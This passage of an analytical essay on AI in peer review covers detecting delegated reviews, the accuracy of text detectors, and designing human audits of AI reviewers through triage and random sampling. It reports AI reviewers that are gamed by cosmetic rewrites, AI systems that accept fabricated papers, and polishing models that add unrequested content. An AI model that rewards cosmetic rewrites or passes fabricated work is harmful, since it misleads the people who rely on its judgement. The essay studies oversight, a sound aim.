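Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, ran Pangram on conference reviews from 2017 and earlier, before language models could have written them, and it labelled none as AI-generated or mixed. This makes it less likely that Pangram is wrong about many of the recent reviews. Reviewers who don't use AI may now write a little more like the AI text they read every day, but this seems unlikely to explain half of all reviews. More plausibly, many reviewers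 used AI, at least to polish their prose, and either didn't answer the survey or didn't admit it.

The true figure could also be higher than 48%. The marks and the detector may both miss a reviewer who delegates the judgement by asking a model whether to reject a paper, then explains the rejection in their own words. They may also flag a reviewer who wrote an independent review and had a model tidy the grammar, which breaks the ban too but doesn't delegate the judgement.

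### Reading the null result

If so many reviewers broke the ban, the two groups in the experiments may have behaved too similarly for any effect to show. Kim and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the ban did change behaviour. Pangram classified 48.2% of the randomised reviewers' reviews as human-written under the ban, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. Of the surveyed reviewers who had not used AI and explained why, 62% mentioned the rules.

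Still, the ban changed only some reviews, so the experiment cannot rule out a larger effect on those reviews than on the average. In the experiment on papers, Pangram classified 58.8% of reviews as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37.0% for papers left under the permissive policy. The ban therefore kept AI out of the wording of about 22 in every 100 reviews. After allowing for chance, the average score could have been up to about 0.05 points higher under the permissive policy than under the ban. If all of that difference came from those 22 reviews, AI involvement raised each of their scores by up to 0.05/0.22, or about 0.23 points on the six-point scale. That would still be a small effect, but several times larger than the table suggests.

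An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), matched similar papers at ICLR 2024 and estimated that an AI-assisted review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, or 4.9 points for borderline papers. At ICML, papers under the permissive policy had about 0.8 more AI-involved reviews each (22% of 3.8), so an effect of that size should have raised their acceptance rate by about 2.6 points, but it was half a point lower, with a margin of error of a little over two points. The ICML result deserves more weight because papers were assigned to the policies at random. The ICLR estimate was also imprecise, so a much smaller true effect could fit both sets of data.

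The null result is weaker evidence on whether AI judges papers well, because the experiment compared two sets of rules for human reviewers. Even the permissive policy prohibited delegation, and the experiment did not randomly assign any reviewers to hand over the judgement. The acceptance rate could also stay at 27% while different papers got in, if AI help made some reviewers too generous and others too harsh.

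Nobody measured whether the reviews were correct, either. If careful human reading is as rare or ineffective as the inserted-flaw test suggests, replacing some of it with AI may not change the outcome much. The null result could then mean that AI help is harmless, or that the reviews were too noisy to show a loss of care.

### How help turns into delegation

The permissive policy was meant to be easier to follow, but 36.5% of the surveyed reviewers who worked under it admitted at least one use of AI that it clearly prohibited. About 24% asked a model for feedback, questions or difficult cases to raise, 16% asked it to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% asked it to identify strengths or weaknesses.

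Many other uses were neither clearly allowed nor clearly prohibited. About 41% had used a model to check whether the paper was technically correct. The policy allowed help with understanding a paper but prohibited help with assessing it, and checking a proof involves both. Another 23% had asked a model to expand their notes into full text. The judgement in such a review may be entirely the reviewer's, or the model may have added criticisms the reviewer never considered.

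Reviewers who acknowledged doubtful uses often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. One felt they did not completely own their review, and another said the model may sometimes have led them to change their final judgement. Most seem to have started with permitted help and gradually gone beyond it. This suggests that lighter workloads and clear examples of what is allowed would prevent some delegation that threats wouldn't, because reviewers who never meant to break a rule have no reason to weigh the penalty for breaking it.

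Saha and colleagues found that models asked to polish a review's language sometimes added new content, especially if the reviewer attached the paper, set a generous word limit, or didn't tell the model to leave the technical content alone. A reviewer who doesn't compare the edited review with the original could submit a criticism that came from the model.

Area chairs also delegated to AI. ICML gave them no specific guidance on it, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used it for their duties. Nearly half of those who described their use had a model combine the reviewers' opinions. The decision on a paper could therefore depend on an AI summary of reviews that AI had partly written, even though everyone involved thought of the tool as an assistant.

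### Who got caught

ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had worked under the ban. Someone checked each flagged review by hand, partly to make sure the reviewer hadn't merely noticed the hidden instructions and mentioned them. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of each person's reviews were flagged.

ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting a paper, and ICML rejected those papers. The other 108 had no such paper for ICML to reject. The penalties also made more work for area chairs, who had to find replacement reviewers in the middle of the process.

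The survey makes it possible to estimate how many violators escaped. About 63% of reviewers worked under the ban, or roughly 10,900 of the 17,310 in the main track. The survey excluded reviewers who had been caught, so its 22.5% applies to the remaining 10,400:

- violators not caught: 0.225 × 10,400 ≈ 2,340
- all violators: 2,340 + 506 ≈ 2,850
- share caught: 506/2,850 ≈ 18%

Fewer than one in five violators were therefore caught, if the reviewers who answered the survey told the truth and were similar to those who didn't answer. The share caught is lower if violators were less likely than others to answer, or if some didn't confess. If Pangram's 48% is the proportion of reviewers who broke the ban, the share is about 10%. It could also be higher, since people who use AI may have been keener to answer a survey about it. If fewer than about 19% of the uncaught reviewers had broken the ban,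 ICML caught more than one in five violators.

All these figures count a reviewer as a violator even if they only asked a model to explain a definition. The marks were meant to catch reviewers who had a model write the entire review, and probably caught a larger share of them. But the marks also seem to have missed a lot of drafting. Under the permissive policy, where a flag had no consequences, only 2.9% of reviews contained the marks, while 16% of surveyed reviewers admitted that a model had drafted an outline or part of a review.

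### Why text detectors cannot carry a penalty

ICML could have flagged far more reviews by punishing everyone whose text Pangram didn't classify as human-written. The problem is the number of innocent people this could affect. Reviewers under the ban wrote about 53,000 reviews. If all of them were honest, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written reviews would accuse about 530 people, more than ICML caught with its marks. (A few people would be accused twice.)

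Saha and colleagues tested how often such mistakes happen. They took 3,499 old human reviews and had several language models polish them, expand their main points, or write new reviews of the same papers from scratch. In total they assembled about 50,000 reviews and tested five detectors. The two commercial ones did much better than the free ones:

| Share labelled "AI" | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
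| Human-written | 0% | 1% |
| Human-written, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded by AI from a human's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written entirely by AI | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The rate in the second row is a serious problem for any policy that allows polishing. If the reviewers under ICML's permissive policy had polished half of their 34,000 reviews, Pangram would have labelled about 530 permitted reviews as AI-generated. The rate also varied with the polishing model, from 0.5% to 5.5% for Pangram and from 1.3% to 9.2% for GPTZero. Organisers can't know which models reviewers will use, and a new one may suddenly raise the rate.

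A complete ban is easier to enforce, because polished reviews then break the rules too and only the first row of the table matters. Pangram's maker reports a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 on human writing, which would mean about five wrongful accusations in 53,000 reviews. Some organisers might accept that number if they also checked each case by hand, but a person can't check a detector's verdict the way ICML could check whether two phrases appeared in a review. The rate is also the company's own figure, and Saha and colleagues warn that the detectors may have seen the old reviews in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

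Waiting for several flags against the same person doesn't make the evidence reliable either. If someone's natural style resembles AI text, the detector may flag all five of their reviews for that reason. With ICML's marks, the organisers drew the phrases separately for each paper, so they could calculate the chance of a reviewer using them by accident without knowing how that reviewer writes.

Detectors are more useful for estimating how common AI text is across a whole conference, where a mistake about one review harms nobody, but even these estimates need care. Pangram's maker announced in 2025 that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues object that the figure probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship. As the third row of the table shows, a review would usually be classified as fully AI-generated even if the reviewer wrote down every main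 point and had a model expand the text from 160 words to 680.

### ICLR's use of detectors

ICLR 2026 allowed its reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. When complaints about AI-written reviews spread in November 2025, ICLR announced that it would punish reviewers for false claims and invented references, if necessary by rejecting their own papers. It asked authors who had received such reviews to send evidence.

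This relied on complaints from people who often had no reason to complain. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) asks why an author would report an AI-written review that recommends acceptance, and AI-written reviews recommend it more often. Complaints would mostly concern harsh reviews, so a reviewer who submitted a favourable AI-written review would probably not be reported.

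ICLR also ran two detectors on all of its more than 75,000 reviews. It told area chairs about a review only if both detectors classified it as entirely AI-generated (ICLR, 2026). The area chairs treated this as one consideration in judging whether the review was poor. Reviewers they repeatedly flagged for poor reviews will lose their place in the pool.

Requiring two detectors to agree removes some false alarms, though fewer than if their errors were independent, because text that one wrongly flags will often be flagged by the other. More importantly, a false alarm only leads to a person taking a second look at the review, which makes this a sensible use of an unreliable test. Its weakness is that area chairs must recognise a poor review, and a fluent AI review with a plausible list of criticisms may look better than an honest short one.

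### Paid labellers

Labellers have a more direct motive to delegate than reviewers do, because a worker paid a fixed fee per item earns more per hour if a machine does the work. In the summer of 2023, months after language models became popular, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to summarise research abstracts. From keystrokes and the text of the summaries, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

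*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, tested ways to prevent this by giving a similar task to 720 workers on Prolific, another marketplace. Without restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used a model. Directly asking workers not to use one reduced this to 24.0%, and adding an obstacle to the request, such as showing the text as an image they couldn't copy, reduced it to about 16%.

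These measures had side effects. When the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI, the workers' summaries kept fewer of the essential keywords, even when the workers appeared to have written them themselves. Disabling copy and paste also removed one of the best clues to who was cheating. An obstacle that worked in 2023 may not work now, since current models read images easily.

Workers were also reluctant to admit using AI. The most reliable clues, such as finishing impossibly fast, identified 31 workers as AI users, but only 11 of them admitted it. ICML's reviewers answered anonymously and had no pay at stake, so they were probably more candid. But if the same share of AI users had admitted it, the survey's 22.5% would mean that over 60% of reviewers used AI.

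The AI summaries in this study kept keywords better than the human ones and were much more alike. A principal who only wants good summaries might reasonably accept this. The harm is greater if the labels are meant to show what people think, as when developers train a model on human preferences. If labellers copy a model's choices, the new model is trained on those choices instead of human ones, and because many labellers copy the same model, its choices are counted many times.

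Text detectors can analyse written summaries, but most labels are just a click or a score. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) therefore develops a way to test whether a model's labels could pass for human ones, based on their correctness and how closely they match human reasoning and subjectivity. If they can pass, a principal who receives only the labels is unlikely to detect evaluators who used a model.

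Some researchers now offer AI suggestions openly instead. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which five people label each of 200 quotations, some with suggestions from a model and some without, and one group learns that the suggestions come from an AI. This design can measure how much the suggestions change people's labels. Studies of secret AI use can't, because nobody knows how the secret users would have answered alone.

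### Concealment at work

Most people who oversee AI will be employees, and many employees already hide their use of it. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% admitted hiding it, for example by presenting AI-generated content as their own. Two thirds had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI.

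Employees at organisations with stricter rules were more likely to report putting company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools: 67% had done so where the employer banned generative AI, 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The report suggests that outright bans may be ineffective.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the figures cover only people who use AI at work. If a ban persuades 80 of 100 employees to give up AI and 14 of the remaining 20 upload company files, the rate among users is 70%. If 60 of 100 employees use AI at a company without a policy and 20 of them upload files, the rate is 33%, but more employees have uploaded files. Employers with more sensitive information may also be more likely to impose a ban. The survey does show that some employees keep using AI despite a ban, and that an employer can't treat a lack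 of reports as evidence that nobody does.

### Ban it, judge the result, or supply the tool

The case for a ban is that it keeps human judgement independent of AI and gives evaluators a clear rule. Authors may want human judgement, as those of 7,041 ICML papers did, and a principal who wants a human check on AI has a similar interest. Some ICML respondents feared that any permitted use would gradually expand until the model did the whole review, and the 36.5% figure gives some support to that fear. The Pangram comparison suggests that a ban changes behaviour even when it is weakly enforced.

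A ban on AI tools mainly burdens the reviewers who obey it. They lose help with their English or with unfamiliar mathematics, while reviewers who ignore the ban keep it. One respondent complained that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". A ban may also drive away volunteers when they are already scarce.

Others would permit AI and hold people responsible for what they sign. This avoids having to distinguish polishing a review from expanding notes into one, and it punishes careless human reviews as readily as careless AI ones. But responsibility is hard to enforce because the principal usually can't tell whether a review is right, which is why it wanted an evaluator. Invented references are easy to prove, but current models make fewer such obvious mistakes, and a delegated review without them will pass. Kim and colleagues suggest adding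 a form on which reviewers describe how they used AI, without stigma, but this depends on reviewers who have little to gain from disclosure.

The third proposal is for the conference to supply its own AI tool and record how reviewers use it. The record would show whether a reviewer asked for an explanation of a theorem or for a complete review, and the tool could refuse to write a complete review. It could also protect confidential papers and give every reviewer the same help. NeurIPS 2026 is trying something similar with volunteers. It randomly assigns them to work without AI, with open-ended AI help, or with more structured AI help.

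Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who want to delegate can still open another tool at home. Employers have more control over work computers, but in the Melbourne survey 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools their employer provided. An official tool therefore has to be at least as good as the public ones. Someone also has to look at the records, and evaluators may dislike their employer reading every question they ask. The approach seems most promising for people who delegate without planning to, since it can stop them when they ask for a verdict.

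Where overseers make many decisions, planted errors can also test for delegation, if the principal chooses errors that popular AI tools miss. If a careful overseer catches a quarter of these, they would miss 20 in a row only about 0.3% of the time, whereas someone who only copies the tool's verdict would miss them all. This test needs no detector for AI-written text and doesn't penalise overseers for using AI, as long as they add something of their own. If tools improve enough to catch every error that careful people can find, a rule against delegation will no longer protect accuracy, and the principal will have to decide what the human check is for.

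## Which outputs should a human examine once AI can do the first review?

An AI review of a full research paper now costs about a dollar, and a review of a short code change presumably costs less. A principal can therefore have AI review every output and save its human evaluators for some of them. The choice of which outputs humans should examine depends on how good the AI reviews are and whether people would catch the AI's mistakes.

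### AI reviews against paid experts

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every criterion they could construct. They used all eligible submissions to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review draft papers before journal submission, which gave them 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality, and former editors of major journals called the human reviews among the best they had seen.

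Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions, one with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and the other with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews of each paper, using a list of topics drawn up beforehand from the paper alone. Because AI judges may prefer AI text, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, checked claims against the manuscripts and asked former editors to judge a sample. The AI reviews won by wide margins. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

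This is strong evidence that AI gives authors better feedback. It is weaker evidence about who should decide what to accept, because rapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive and not to worry about whether the paper meets a journal's standard. A judge who works through a list of topics may also reward reviews for covering more of them, which is easy for an AI. King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers.

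*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a less one-sided result. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Significance of the correct ones (0 to 2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
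|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. They often went wrong because they didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material across long files, or treated minor issues as serious. Each AI review could contain at most five criticisms, while human reviews had no limit. A reviewer with this limit has good reason to leave out trivial criticisms, which would raise the average significance of the rest, although Kim, Yoon and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter test for the AI.

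Newer models seem to have caught up with human reviewers in accuracy. The models in the table made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 made far fewer than rapidPeer's experts. This comparison is rough because the studies used different papers and judges. On an automatic benchmark that Kim, Yoon and colleagues built from their scientists' ratings, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored only 41% and 51%. All of these models now have successors.

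### Reviewers who notice the same things

A second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two humans. This sevenfold ratio overstates the difference, because the human reviews were about twice as long, and longer lists produce more pairs that can't match. But the AI reviews contained only about four points each, so a 21% match rate suggests that two AI reviewers shared most of their points. Two humans shared about a quarter of theirs.

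An AI reviewer is much less redundant when paired with a human reviewer. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms that a given human raised, almost the same share as another human did, and 26% of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing any human had raised. A paper's second review should therefore come from a different kind of reviewer than the first, if possible.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and a Claude model review 60 papers from ICLR 2026, and found a similar pattern in the wording of the reviews. AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did, and each model also repeated itself across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers. The difference was much smaller among the reviews that ICLR received, perhaps because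 reviewers use varied prompts and edit the results. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if a detector had labelled them fully AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise.

Baumann and colleagues also found that AI scores predicted the final decision less well than human scores did. Among 8,015 ICLR papers with both kinds of review, an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one 82% of the time using human scores and 71% of the time using AI scores. This is weaker evidence against AI judgement than it looks, because area chairs made the decisions after reading the reviews, most of which were human, and may have discounted those that looked AI-written. Most papers also had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average less noisy.

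The evidence that AI reviewers can be gamed is more troubling. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers using each paper's source file and an AI review of it, without running any new experiments. This cost about 25 cents per paper and raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more cautious verbs and more uses of "robust". Clearer prose may raise human reviewers' scores too, but one rewriting method raised the scores given by several AI models, whereas pleasing one human reviewer doesn't help with the next. The newer GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5.1 at rewriting papers to gain points, and as a reviewer it still gave rewritten papers higher scores.

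AI reviewers can also accept research that never took place. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, describe an experiment in which AI agents fabricated papers and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviews questioned a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. Liu and colleagues also report an audit of automated research systems in which accuracy at detecting hidden flaws rose from 53.7% with the manuscript alone to 81.5% with the working files. A principal usually has its agent's logs and code, so it should give them to the first reviewer.

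### AI beside the human reviewer

At its 2026 conference, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. GPT-5 examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps, then wrote a review, criticised it and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

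Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

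Biswas and colleagues also measured detection directly, using 783 errors that a model had inserted into published papers. The full system found 64% of them, while a single prompt found 43%. The full system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). Its 64% overall rate looks far better than the result of the earlier conference test, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. However, the papers and errors were different, and the benchmark didn't count false alarms.

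An AI can instead check the human reviewers' work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, sent reviewers private suggestions about an hour after they submitted a review. The model looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers revised 27% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it omits reviews that were selected for feedback but needed no suggestions. Among all selected reviews, at least 22% were revised, which is still a large effect.

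Researchers who didn't know which reviews had been revised found the revised ones clearer and more informative. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and padding alone raises such ratings, so this doesn't show that the criticisms became more accurate. Still, the approach uses AI to improve the human's work and leaves the judgement to the human.

Conferences still reserve decisions for people. In 2027, CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, will use automated tools to check submissions for completeness, suggest reviewers and point out possible reasons for early rejection. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, by the organisers Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026), argues that "humans and automated systems fail in different ways". If so, the principal should send people the outputs on which the AI is most likely to fail.

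### Spending reviews near the decision line

Conferences began rationing reviewers' attention before AI could review papers well. AAAI 2021 first gave each paper two reviews. If both confidently recommended rejection, the organisers rejected the paper. Otherwise, they assigned two more reviewers. This rule removed 2,615 papers, or 37%, after two reviews each instead of the usual three.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues estimated how many good papers this rule rejected by looking at papers that had advanced to the second phase regardless of score, because an early review was missing or its reviewer was unsure. They drew pairs from each paper's eventual reviews and checked how often the conference had accepted a paper that the pair would have rejected. They estimated the chance at 2.9%. At that rate, the conference would have accepted about 76 of the 2,615 papers the rule rejected.

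Two-phase reviewing ends after the first round only if the output is rejected. This suits AI outputs because a wrong rejection often means only another attempt, while a wrong approval can do lasting damage. But the method saves little reviewing when most outputs are good, because every good output has to pass both rounds.

Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, propose using AI to find the borderline papers before anyone has read them. A model sees two papers at a time and picks the better one. From many such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, estimates a strength *θ* for each paper so that

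P(paper *i* beats paper *j*) = exp(*θᵢ*) / (exp(*θᵢ*) + exp(*θⱼ*)).

The strengths give a ranking, and papers close to the expected acceptance line get an extra review. Compared with giving the extra reviews at random, the expected number of better decisions is

(*ρs* − *s*²) × *N* × *Δ*,

where *N* is the number of papers, *s* the share that get an extra review, *ρ* the share of the AI's borderline papers that really are borderline, and *Δ* how much more often an extra review changes the decision on a borderline paper than on another one.

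GPT-5-mini made 20,000 comparisons of 1,000 papers from ICLR 2025 for about $120. Of the 30% of papers it placed near the acceptance line, 41% belonged there according to the conference's decisions and scores. Random selection would have got 30% right. With 30,000 papers and an estimated *Δ* of 0.024, the formula gives 24 better decisions.

That is a modest gain from choosing where to place 9,000 reviews, and given the uncertainty in *Δ* alone, it could be anywhere from 3 to 45. "Better" is also optimistic, because *Δ* counts every changed decision, including changes for the worse. But ranking all 30,000 papers would cost only a few thousand dollars, and in a small test on 20 papers, more capable models tended to agree more closely with the human ordering.

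A principal can also divide the judgement instead of the outputs. In Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, an AI rates each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness, a person rates only a few of them, and a statistical model predicts the final score from all the ratings. If the score is a weighted sum and the AI's errors on different aspects are unrelated, a human rating of one aspect is worth

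(weight of the aspect)² × (variance in the human rating that the AI's ratings don't explain).

For example, suppose novelty has a weight of 0.6 and an unexplained variance of 1, while clarity has a weight of 0.3 and an unexplained variance of 0.5. A human rating is then worth 0.36 for novelty and 0.045 for clarity, so the principal should ask about novelty.

Tan and colleagues predicted scores for roughly 3,400 ICLR papers about as well with 20–30% of the human information as with all of it. Reviewers would save a smaller share of their time, because someone who rates only novelty and soundness still has to read most of the paper. The approach should save more time where an expert can examine one aspect separately, such as whether a code change handles passwords safely.

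### Sending people the cases the AI finds hard

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a simpler way to divide the work. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from an AI's answers was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. Where confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict of human raters replaced the AI's.

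| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of about five people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they were right on 71.3% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, while the AI was right on only 60.5%. To produce the last row, people who saw the AI's evidence must have got about 85% of those sentences right. When they also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As people got better with practice, evidence stopped helping them, and help that hinted more strongly at an answer made them worse.

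These gains may be hard to reproduce in practice. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on the same sentences, so the reported gains are probably slightly too high. They used about five people per sentence. People would also outperform a better AI rater on fewer sentences.

Relying on confidence also left many mistakes unreviewed. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 were among the 280 low-confidence sentences. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences that no human looked at.

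### A hundred checks for a thousand outputs

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 code changes in a week, 50 of which contain a serious fault, and human reviewers have time to check 100. Assume for now that a person who checks a faulty change always finds the fault. Checking 100 changes at random would then find about five of the 50 faults.

The team can find many more faults if an AI reviewer first ranks the changes from most to least suspicious. If the top 100 contain 40 of the faults, checking those 100 finds all 40, eight times as many as checking 100 at random.

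But the team sees only that 40 of the 100 changes it checked were faulty. It would see the same result if the other 900 contained no faults, ten or 300. It can calculate how often the AI was right to flag a change, but not how many faults the AI missed, and checking the top 100 again next week won't change that. If a new version of the coding agent starts making a kind of mistake that the AI reviewer doesn't recognise, the number of faults found may even fall, and the team may conclude that the agent has improved.

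The AAAI pilot used both kinds of check. A second model read every AI review to find offensive, biased or incomplete ones, and people inspected those it flagged. This doesn't show how many bad reviews the second model missed. To look for invented references, Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews through a detector. It flagged ten, and a manual check found only one real mistake, a wrong venue. Because the sample was random, the result is evidence about all 22,977 reviews, though nobody manually checked the 1,346 citations that the detector accepted.

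The team could therefore check the 80 most suspicious changes and 20 drawn at random from the remaining 920. If the top 80 contain 36 faults, 14 are left among the 920, and the random checks will find 0.3 of them on average. The team would find nearly four fewer faults a week than if it checked only the most suspicious changes, but it would learn something about changes it would otherwise never see.

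### What twenty random checks can detect

If a share *m* of the unchecked changes is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one faulty change is about 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

| Faulty share of the 920 | Faulty changes | Chance that 20 checks include one | Chance that 300 checks include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 26% |
| 1.5% | 14 | 26% | 99% |
| 5% | 46 | 64% | Almost 100% |
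| 15% | 138 | 96% | Almost 100% |

Twenty checks will usually reveal a filter that has failed badly, but they can't show that a filter works well. If 14 of the 920 changes are faulty, the checks will find none of them about three times in four. When the checks find no faults, up to 14% of the changes, or 128, could still be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding one fault is consistent with anything from one or two faulty changes to about 230, so it is a good reason to draw more random changes immediately.

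The estimate becomes more precise as weekly checks accumulate. After 15 weeks the team has 300 random checks, and if none found a fault, the share of faulty changes is probably below 1%. The team can combine checks from different weeks only while the coding agent and the AI reviewer stay the same. If it replaces either one every few months, it has to restart the count each time, and the sample may never include a fault that occurs once in a thousand changes.

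People also miss faults. If a check catches only half of them, the chance of noticing a 15% failure rate falls from 96% to 79%. Overseers are likely to be least careful with changes they know came from the low-risk pile, so the randomly chosen changes should go unlabelled into the same queue as the suspicious ones. More than a third of the items in that queue then contain a fault, which should keep people alert without many planted errors.

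The team can randomly check some kinds of changes at a higher rate than others. If 100 of the 920 changes affect payments, the team could check ten of those and ten of the other 820. Each fault found among the payment changes then represents about ten faults in that group, and each one found elsewhere represents about 82. The estimate is still valid as long as every change has a known chance of selection.

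A small human sample can also correct an AI's totals. Kim, Yoon and colleagues needed to know which of 65,704 pairs of criticisms made the same point, so they had GPT-5.4 judge them all and compared it with human labels on 164 pairs. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly called 3.2% of the others a match. The corrected share is therefore

(reported share − 3.2%) / (87.1% − 3.2%).

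If the model labels 6% of pairs as matches, the true figure is about 3.3%, so the uncorrected figure is nearly double the true one. Humans also have to label some of the pairs that the model marked as different, for the same reason that the team has to check some changes that look safe.

Random checks may also affect what people submit. In the model of Liu and colleagues, authors choose between work designed to get accepted and riskier exploratory work, and reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exploratory work is worth 2 points more to an author when all reviewing is careful and 3 points less when all of it is superficial. Work designed for acceptance is then the better choice once more than 40% of reviewing is superficial. If this leads to more submissions, reviewers have less time for each and become even more superficial. Enough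 careful audits can reverse this cycle. The same argument applies to any contributor who knows that humans see only what the AI flags, since that person needs to satisfy only the AI.

### Juries and mutual supervision

A human check can be wrong, and for some outputs one person's verdict shouldn't be final. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a consequential judgement should count only after an independent second evaluator has checked whether it is clear and supported by evidence, so that no reviewer can turn their own criticism into a recommendation alone. This would stop an unsupported objection from getting a good paper rejected, but it needs more evaluators, who are already scarce.

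A jury is a more labor-intensive version, in which several people judge the same output separately and the majority decides. In the DeepMind results, a majority of about five people was right only 5.5 percentage points more often than one person. If each person had the same chance of being right on every sentence and their mistakes were unrelated, the gain would have been about 15 points. Juries correct one person's slips, but they do little about a sentence that misleads almost everyone. With 100 checks a week, a team that used juries of five could examine only 20 changes, so it makes sense to keep juries for disputed, high-stakes cases.

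Under mutual supervision, people check the AI's verdicts and the AI checks theirs. The suggestions to ICLR reviewers were an example of AI checking people, and random checks of an AI reviewer are how people check the AI. Each side should record its verdict before seeing the other's so that the checks are independent. A third evaluator can then settle any disagreement.

Settling disagreements between the AI and the human reviewer takes up a substantial share of the available human checks. If the AI is right 88% of the time and a person 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on a yes-or-no question about 31% of the time. A team with 100 human checks could then use about 76 for first checks and 24 to settle disagreements. Disagreements would probably be more common on the most suspicious outputs. Letting another AI break the tie would save human checks, but AI reviewers tend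 to make the same points, so the second AI would too often repeat the first one's mistake.

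## Can those who produce the outputs be made to share the cost of checking them?

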